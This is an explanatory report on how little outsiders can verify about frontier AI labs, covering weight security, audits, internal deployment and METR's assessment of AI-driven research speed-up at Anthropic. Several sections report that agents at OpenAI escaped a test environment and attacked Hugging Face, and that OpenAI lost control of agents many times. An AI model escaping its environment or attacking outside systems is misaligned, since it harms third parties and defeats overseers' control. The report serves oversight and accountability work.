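# What outside observers cannot verify about frontier AI labs

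## What outsiders can see, and how much it proves

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that develops AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so a lab that stopped improving its models would soon drop out of the group.

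Frontier AI labs publish a fair amount about how they operate. A new model comes with a system card, which describes the tests and safeguards. Most of the leading labs also have a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some publish risk reports, in which they argue that the danger from their models is acceptable. They also withhold a good deal, including how well they guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model), what they do with unreleased models, and what their boards discuss.

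People who never use an AI product have reason to care about what outsiders can see of the labs' work. In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately leaves them out during training and experiments. If so, outsiders could not have discovered the danger by testing the public models. No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press, for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026),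 that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major lab has identified. If that is true, people outside the other labs have reason to worry too.

### Five kinds of observer

The public can read what the labs publish and test their products. The law now requires some of these publications, though the companies still write them. For instance, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of several frontier AI laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

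Raters are organisations that grade labs on safety, mostly from public documents. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators (items on which a rater judges a lab). They used public material and the companies' answers to a survey, up to 3 June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A rater therefore knows what a diligent member of the public could know, plus whatever a company chooses to write in a questionnaire.

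An evaluator is an outside organisation that a lab allows to test its models or examine its practices, usually under contract. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and the contracts were confidential and written case by case. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that evaluators may publish what they find on a released model, but that results from testing before release fall under a nondisclosure agreement or need its approval. It also said that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards.

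Contractual access can still be extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access to their most capable internal models. This included raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Government testers also belong in this group, at least where labs consent to the testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's dealings with the American and British government institutes for AI testing as voluntary agreements.

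Embedded evaluators work inside the lab, with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they are needed because outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, while the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this work itself, so it has an interest in the answer. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A month later, OpenAI announced a programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

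Outside groups described as "embedded" in a lab can still have limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that nobody in OpenAI's programme can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

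Officials with legal powers can demand documents and go to court if they do not get them, but so far this has produced less than one might expect. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. IBTimes UK cautions in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

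An observer with more legal power does not necessarily see more. METR cannot compel anyone to disclose anything, but it read raw chains of thought because four companies agreed to it. California had subpoenas and says it received redacted correspondence. The state was free to publish, though, and it put the figure of 80 in a public court filing without asking OpenAI.

### What an adequate lab would look like

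Observers also need some idea of what they are looking for. An adequacy criterion is a condition an AI project should meet before anyone trusts it with very dangerous systems, and one early list comes from the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good project would look like. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across the board.) His six criteria are:

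- Trustworthy command: the people who control the project, in law and in practice, deserve trust with what it builds.
- Research closure: the project can keep its ideas and code inside a trusted group, so that they do not get out by default.
- Strong operational security: outsiders, foreign intelligence agencies included, cannot steal the code or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
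- Common good commitment: leaders and staff are credibly committed to people's welfare now and to a good long-term future.
- Alignment mindset: someone with real technical authority can devise deep new ways of keeping AI to its intended goals, and everyone expects this to be very hard.
- Requisite resources: the project has the computing power, talent and private insights to stay a year or more ahead of less cautious rivals.

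One man wrote this list nine years ago, and parts of it depend on his view that a leak of the code could by itself lead to worldwide catastrophe. Someone who doubts that will want much less closure. Closure also makes outside checking harder, since a lab that fully met the criterion would give outsiders less to look at. The list is still useful as a set of definitions because it covers much more than the properties of a model that an evaluator can test.

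A good result for one part of a lab is weak evidence about the rest. Yudkowsky argues that merging a project that screens its staff with one that only has them sign nondisclosure agreements produces a project with unscreened staff. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors of a similar problem, which they call portfolio blindness. A lab runs many models at once, and an audit can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier internal system goes unexamined.

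### Why a fact stays hidden

Sometimes a lab withholds information by choice, and the best clue is that a competitor has published the same kind of information. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with publishing its model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any user input. If one lab publishes such an item and nothing bad follows, a rival will struggle to argue that it must keep its own private.

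In other cases publication would do harm. Brundage and colleagues note that labs already hold back details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and they expect labs to withhold more as criminals and states misuse AI systems. Most outsiders should want that information to stay private. But a lab can also cite harm to hide something merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell the difference. Someone who has seen the missing material can help them judge. Under the arrangement with Anthropic that UA.News describes, METR may explain publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed from a report and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

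A third group of facts is published in a form that the public cannot check. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relies substantially on non-public evidence: internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and an internal survey on the use of models. Anthropic published summaries of the results, but readers cannot find out how the survey questions were worded or which tests the lab left out. METR saw some of the underlying material, while everyone else has to trust either the summaries or METR.

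The hardest facts for outsiders to see are those that no document could contain. One is whether the board would stop a profitable release if the evidence called for it, which may not be settled in any definite form until the board faces that decision. Another is whether anyone has copied the weights, because a clean log is also consistent with a theft that left no trace. A third is whether the lab would have held back its last model if a test had gone the other way, which nobody can observe because the test did not go that way.

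Disclosure does not solve these cases, because the lab may not know the answer either. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If so, an inspector with access to every internal record during the attack would presumably have found no report of it. Inspectors may also be unable to judge what they see. Yudkowsky thinks people with only ordinary caution about AI may be unable to recognise a deeper alignment mindset when they meet one. If he is right, many inspectors could not tell whether a lab meets his fifth criterion, however much the lab showed them.

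### What would an outsider see if the claim were false?

Suppose a lab announces that its security is strong. How much this proves depends on what outsiders would have seen if the security were weak. If they would have seen much the same announcement, it is very weak evidence of strong security.

One can put a number on this. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, turn it into odds and multiply by the ratio:

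odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, 95% of secure labs publish a reassuring statement about their security, and so do 90% of insecure ones. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so an outsider who gave a lab even odds of being secure would move from 50% to 51% after reading its statement. If an independent team then tried to break into each lab, and 90% of secure labs passed this test against 20% of insecure ones, the ratio would be 4.5. A pass would move an outsider who started at 50% to 82%.

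Suppose there are 100 secure labs and 100 insecure ones. If 95 of the secure labs and 90 of the insecure ones issue a reassuring statement about their security, then 95 of the 185 labs that do so are secure, or about 51%. If 90 of the secure labs and 20 of the insecure ones pass a break-in test, then 90 of the 110 that pass are secure, or about 82%.

| Invented observation | If the lab is secure | If it is insecure | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
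| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes a reassuring statement | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Publishes no such statement | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Passes an independent test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Fails an independent test | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 11% |

On these numbers, silence changes the outsider's belief much more than the statement does, because silence is rare. Ten reassuring statements would raise a 50% belief to 63% if they were independent, but statements from one company's press office are far from independent, so the real increase would be smaller. The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who gave the lab only a 20% chance of being secure would reach 53% after the passed test and 21% after the statement.

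In real cases nobody knows these percentages, so outsiders have to guess how likely an insecure lab would be to pass. A check that has sometimes gone against a lab deserves more weight than one that never has. METR's checks have gone against labs. In its original review of the Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. A pass deserves less weight if the lab controls which results are published. If a lab can hire three evaluators, one after another, and announce only a pass, the invented figures above give an insecure lab a 49% chance of at least one pass, against 99.9% for a secure one, treating the tests as independent. The ratio drops from 4.5 to about 2, and an outsider who hears of the pass should be only 67% confident that the lab is secure. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from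 shopping for favourable auditors in this way.

Anyone applying the test first needs to state the claim precisely. A clean result on a finished model may be good evidence that the model behaves well. But the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for the claim that nothing went wrong during training, since an agent could have escaped months earlier and the finished model might still pass.

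## Security of model weights and internal systems

A lab that calls its security strong may mean several things, and good evidence for one can be irrelevant to another. Most of the discussion concerns the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains why. Rebuilding a frontier model from scratch requires its training data, a huge amount of computing power and the lab's improvements in method, whereas someone who steals the weights needs only the model's basic design, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

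A security claim is partly a claim about who can reach the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at the labs and government specialists, and they disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Even an outsider who learned a lab's number would have to decide which experts were right before concluding anything from it. The experts agreed much more about insiders (employees and others with legitimate access), whom they generally regarded as a significant source of risk.

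A lab making a security claim also needs to specify which systems it covers. RAND considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the lab's internal use, the public service for customers, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. A lab could truthfully describe the security of its public service but leave out the research systems where staff work on unreleased models.

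Keeping a model inside a test environment is a different problem. RAND built its security levels around human attackers, and a lab could hold off a criminal gang and still lose control of its own agents, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Anthropic now plans for both threats. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it will log all critical AI development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

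A lab can report only the intrusions it detects, so an honest report of no intrusions could mean that none occurred or that the lab failed to notice them.

### RAND's five levels

RAND sorts security into five levels according to the attacker a system should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | How firmly RAND puts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
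| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people running untargeted mass attacks | Can likely thwart them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Can likely thwart most |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Can likely thwart them |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, in the standard operations they can run more than 100 times a year | Can likely thwart most |
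| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. The first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed to that level from the start. An inspector could check a lab against a written standard, but the standard's existence doesn't mean that any lab meets it.

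A lab that says it is at SL3 could mean that it has put in place the measures RAND lists for that level, or that a criminal syndicate would actually fail to breach it. An inspector with access could confirm the measures item by item, but the second claim is a forecast. RAND describes its lists as rough minimums, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about nearly everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. An inspector who found every SL4 measure in place would therefore still not know whether the lab could stop the attackers that level is meant to stop.

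Even if a security forecast is correct, a lab can still lose its weights. RAND notes that its estimates of what attackers can do describe a single operation, and that the chance of a success rises with the number of attempts. If a lab stops 95% of serious attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 60% chance of stopping ten in a row. RAND also counts 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories, and warns that extra spending on one category doesn't make up for gaps in another.

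### What labs put in writing

Outsiders can't look up a lab's security level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a security researcher said the levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" before giving her own estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the frontier labs at roughly SL3, which would mean they can disrupt criminals and insiders but not nation-states. Both estimates are informed guesses that readers can't check. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their weights, because companies rarely disclose anything about it.

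Anthropic's web page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a list from October 2024 of 17 kinds of security control that the company planned for its more dangerous models. The controls include requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, analysing logs centrally and hiring outside penetration testers, who try to break in with the owner's permission. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding and said that many of the measures were already in place, but did not say which ones.

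Those controls belonged to a standard that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Until May 2025 the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a government's control. That month Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, which it described as a minor revision. It also published a report that month on putting the standard into effect, with sections on threat actors, monitoring and audits. ASL-3 differs on insiders from RAND's SL3, which is meant to cover them.

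The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. SL4 appears only in the recommendations. Anthropic thinks the industry would likely need security "roughly in line with" SL4 for models that could stand in for scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. For the latter, it also wants protection against malicious insiders, up to and including the company's CEO. For itself, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on ASL-3 and to run ambitious research projects on security. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, attributes this to Anthropic's view that some of its older commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

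Published security plans, like reassuring statements, are weak evidence of a lab's security, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A change to those plans can be stronger evidence, because a lab that could already withstand sophisticated insiders would have little reason to exclude them from its standard. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of such labs would make that edit anyway, perhaps because a lawyer asked for it, compared with 50% of labs that could not withstand them. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, and someone who gave the lab even odds of withstanding sophisticated insiders should lower that probability to about 17%. This method is a little unfair to Anthropic, since outsiders can't see a lab narrow a standard it never published.

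### Certificates and bug bounties

Business customers commonly ask software suppliers for two kinds of outside assurance, SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes a system, such as its service for customers, and the controls that protect it. The accountants then examine the controls against published criteria. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers whether the company designed its controls suitably as of one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, for instance by sampling whether the company closed the accounts of people who had left. The full report normally goes only to customers and others who agree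 to keep it confidential, while the public sees a badge.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification chooses which part of its business the certificate will cover, assesses its own risks and selects controls, and it must justify leaving out any on the standard's reference list. An outside certification body checks that the company has this process and follows it, and returns every year during the certificate's three-year life. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic described a risk-based approach "aligned with" ISO 27001, which is the company's own judgement, whereas "certified" means that an outside auditor has checked the company's process.

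Neither kind of auditor tries to determine whether a particular attacker would succeed. By comparison, RAND's list for SL3 includes test attacks by an elite, well-funded external team with access to the system's design and code. The audits may also exclude the systems where researchers handle unreleased weights, because the company sets the scope.

The value of a certificate as evidence depends on the claim it is supposed to support. Suppose that 95% of labs at SL2 or above hold a SOC 2 report and that 50% of labs below SL2 do. Learning that a lab holds one then raises a 50% belief that it has reached SL2 to 66%. The report is nearly useless as evidence that a lab has reached SL4, since almost every lab at SL3 will have one too. If 99% of labs at SL4 and 95% of labs at SL3 hold one, a 50% belief that a lab is at SL4 rather than SL3 rises only to 51%. An ISO certificate states its scope, and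 one that named the systems holding the weights would be stronger evidence than one that named a chat product.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who find and report flaws. RAND includes such programmes in its list for SL2. However, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a bounty for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards against misuse. A lab could have excellent defences against jailbreaks and look after its weights badly, so this bounty is almost no evidence of protection against theft (the ratio is again about 1). A bounty covering the company's own systems would be better evidence, provided the lab published how many people had tried, how much it paid and what they found. A report of no serious findings means little if few people searched, and only briefly.

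### Breaches that became public

A disclosed breach counts against a lab because it shows that someone got in, but it also shows that the lab noticed and chose to report it. A lab that has disclosed three small intrusions may be more secure than one that has disclosed none and keeps poor logs.

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, in April 2026. Using a model is much less serious than having its weights, because a lab can cut off a user but can't recall copied weights.

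By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Outsiders know about those leaks because the models appeared online. A government that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to post them, so outsiders might not learn of the theft.

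The best-known intrusion at a frontier lab took more than a year to become public. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times reported it in July 2024, in an article republished as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article's two anonymous sources said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and therefore saw no threat to national security.

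After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI told the Times that it appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure. Fortune (2024) also covered the breach but took the story from the Times, so it is not independent evidence.

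For about fifteen months, then, the public record showed no sign of the break-in, even though OpenAI had told its whole staff. The judgement that the hacker worked alone may have been right, but outsiders had no chance to question it, and OpenAI did not ask law enforcement to check it. Silence was easier to defend at the time. The Star's article mentions studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others which found AI not significantly more dangerous than a search engine, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that theft of its latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful. But in its 2026 policy, Anthropic treats stolen weights as a possible route to catastrophe.

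The hacker took know-how but not model weights, so OpenAI could truthfully have said throughout that nobody had stolen a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level scheme to know-how, which is harder to contain because some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### "Nobody has stolen our weights"

Suppose a lab says this, and nobody has reported otherwise. For a theft to become public, the lab normally has to detect it and then someone has to disclose it. If the chance of detection is *d* and the chance of disclosure after detection is *p*, then

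chance of public silence after a theft = 1 − *d* × *p*

If there was no theft, silence is practically certain. An employee with full access to the security team's records doesn't depend on disclosure, so their chance of seeing no sign of a theft that did happen is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the chance that the lab detects it. The table starts from an invented 20% chance that a theft has occurred.

| Invented thief | Chance the lab detects it | Chance someone then discloses it | Outsider's belief in a theft, after silence | Insider's belief, after clean records |
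| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal gang | 50% | 50% | 16% | 11% |
| State agency | 10% | 50% | 19% | 18% |

The insider learns roughly twice as much as the outsider in the case of the criminal gang. Neither learns much in the case of the state agency, because the theft would probably have left no sign for the insider to see. The low detection figure is made up, but there is evidence for assuming a low one. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

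A lab can affect *d*. The weights of a frontier model are very large (terabytes when RAND wrote), so copying them is easier to detect than copying a document. If a lab keeps every copy on a few monitored machines and limits how fast data can leave them, its staff can reasonably say that nobody removed a full copy by that route in that period. That claim depends on the list of copies being complete and on nobody having altered the logs. RAND's SL4 measures include protecting those logs in hardware. This is good evidence about one route over one period, and a lab cannot get closer than that to proving the general claim. A long period without a known incident adds little evidence. Anthropic conceded in an early post on security that precautions can feel unnecessary when everything is going well.

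### Secrecy, and who might check

One reason labs publish so little about their security is that details help attackers. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is redacted partly to avoid giving threat actors too much information about current protections. All full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, get the full text. RAND accepts the argument in general. It writes that security teams know a good deal they can't responsibly share, and one of its SL4 measures is to treat the details of the weight-security system as sensitive.

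The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the security level a lab believes it has reached, who last tested it, when, and the result. RAND has already published what each level contains. A lab at SL2 might still prefer not to disclose its level, since that could encourage attackers. But a lab that had passed a hard test would have much less to lose by saying so, which is a reason to read silence on these points as mildly bad news.

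The usual answer to secrecy about security details is to let someone trustworthy examine them without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, and they want frontier AI audits to cover information security, including protection against model theft. The board would get the full report, with a summary published for everyone else. Some members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material on the lab's premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

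Every auditor adds a risk of leaks, and the Mythos Preview case did begin with a contractor's access. This seems to me a reason to be careful about what auditors take away, but not much of a reason to keep them out. Someone checking security needs access to configurations, logs and staff, but not a copy of the weights.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise recommends that security concerns should not delay safety-critical evaluation, and proposes agreed tiers of access.

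A lab could also use its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares the organisational and security trade-offs of in-house, shared and outsourced versions. In-house auditors keep secrets among fewer people, but outsiders give their findings less weight. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. If a lab chooses the date of a break-in test, however, a pass is weaker evidence of good security, because a lab with weak security can prepare for it.

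Published independent assessments of how well a named lab guards its weights are hard to find for 2025 and 2026. Private ones may well exist, since RAND expects mandatory external reviews from security level 2 (SL2) upwards and penetration testers normally report to the client who hired them.

Some outside checks that appear to cover the security of model weights and internal systems do not. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes agreements that give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre, which had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, tests the models' capabilities and security, not whether the company could prevent their theft. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the section on automated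 research. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions under its policy checks whether the company followed its own procedures and explicitly excludes substantive outcomes.

The external review of Anthropic's risk reports comes closest to an outside check on security. The reports must describe security measures and discuss how effective they are, and reviewers receive an almost unredacted version. Anthropic requires this review only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version has significant redactions, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at other times. Reviewers must have experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic may divide a report among specialists, but its selection criteria don't mention information security. Anthropic sends reviewers the report and answers their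 follow-up questions, so even a security expert would judge Anthropic's description of its defences without testing them.

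## Models used inside the company, and incidents there

A lab can also do harm with a model it has never released. Staff use unreleased models to write code, run experiments and build the next model, and their tests of new models sometimes go wrong. This internal use, or internal deployment, starts before the public hears about a model.

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model when the lab starts selling it. The lab publishes a system card, journalists try the product, and independent testers can buy access. A model used only inside the lab has no launch and often no system card. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not require them to publish a list of those models.

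Months can pass before outsiders learn that a lab has finished training a model. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it covers three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, more than three months before METR published the assessment, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic supplied these codenames for METR's use, and its own staff use different names.

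METR had been warning about this since at least January 2025, when it argued in an *Updates* post that testing models before public release does not adequately manage their risks, because they can be dangerous before then.

### What an outsider would need to know

To judge the danger from internal use, an outsider would need to know which models staff use, how much more capable those models are than the ones on sale, and how many agents are running. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, counted about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test, about 700 of which joined the attack. A single agent, with no others to work with, would probably have done less damage.

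What agents are allowed to do can matter more than how many there are. An agent that suggests code to a programmer is much less dangerous than one that can change the training software or reach the internet without asking. An outsider would also want to know whether a person or another program reads what the agents do, how soon, and with what power to stop them. Ten thousand closely watched agents without internet access may be safer than fifty unwatched ones with administrator rights. A lab could give reassuring answers to most of these questions and still have a serious problem with one of them.

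Labs have volunteered a fair amount about how heavily they use AI, but much less about permissions and monitoring. Alphabet says that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also said that its staff used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. These disclosures don't show what an agent can do without a person's approval.

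METR's Frontier Risk Report came closer. This pilot exercise assessed the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published it on 19 May, nine weeks after the period ended, which is long enough for a lab to start using a new model. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

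The Future of Life Institute also surveys companies. The survey for its summer 2026 index has three questions on internal deployment, compared with 16 on whistleblowing policies and six on outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, but their answers are self-reported. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba Cloud did not return it, so the Institute's reviewers had only public material for those four.

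The Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after", which suggests that its reviewers thought OpenAI had been doing this in the wrong order. It credited Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to internal deployment, and the Chinese company Z.ai with some measures against threats from internal deployment. A framework that covers internal use is a promise about how a lab will behave, but it is still worth having because outsiders can at least notice if the lab later weakens it.

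### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides much more detailed evidence. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether something would soon slow progress down. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

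METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees on a wide range of subjects, which were agreed beforehand and excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

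In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see. METR saw unreleased models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with sample tasks and answers. It saw records of the computing power used for training, how efficiently Anthropic used it, and which staff contributed to which advances. It could also see how much code each team wrote, how much the company spent on running agents, what staff said in internal surveys, and what Anthropic had written about research done by AI on its own. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. METR believes the two employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up.

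The main measurement uses a single score for each model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that of the earlier period. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it reflects doubts about the method of calculation as well as the uncertainty within it.

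Those doubts are substantial. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 when METR varied its choices in the analysis. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this gap may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

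The baseline matters because the result is a ratio. Suppose a lab's score used to grow by 10 points a year and now grows by 20 (these numbers are invented). Its rate has doubled, but if the lab had been slow to get going and a normal rate for the industry was 14, then 20 is only 1.4 times normal. METR gives Anthropic's unusually low growth rate from 2023 to 2025 as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress may be slower on other tasks. METR also gives reasons its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again recently and that the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness.

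### How much of it was due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, AI explains about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the central estimate, and without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

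Other people's figures for the effect of AI on Anthropic's work range from less than 2 to 12. They differ mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 times | How much more productive staff felt with the most capable internal model, October 2026 | Informal polls of staff |
| 8 times | Code merged per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | Anthropic |
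| More than 2 times | One researcher's total output, worked out from the code figure | Kwa |
| Less than 2 times | Speed of internal research compared with doing it without AI, August 2026 | Anthropic |
| 1.9 times | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | METR |

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff answered them on Slack with little effort. A person who works faster also does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The figure from the polls had also doubled within a few months.

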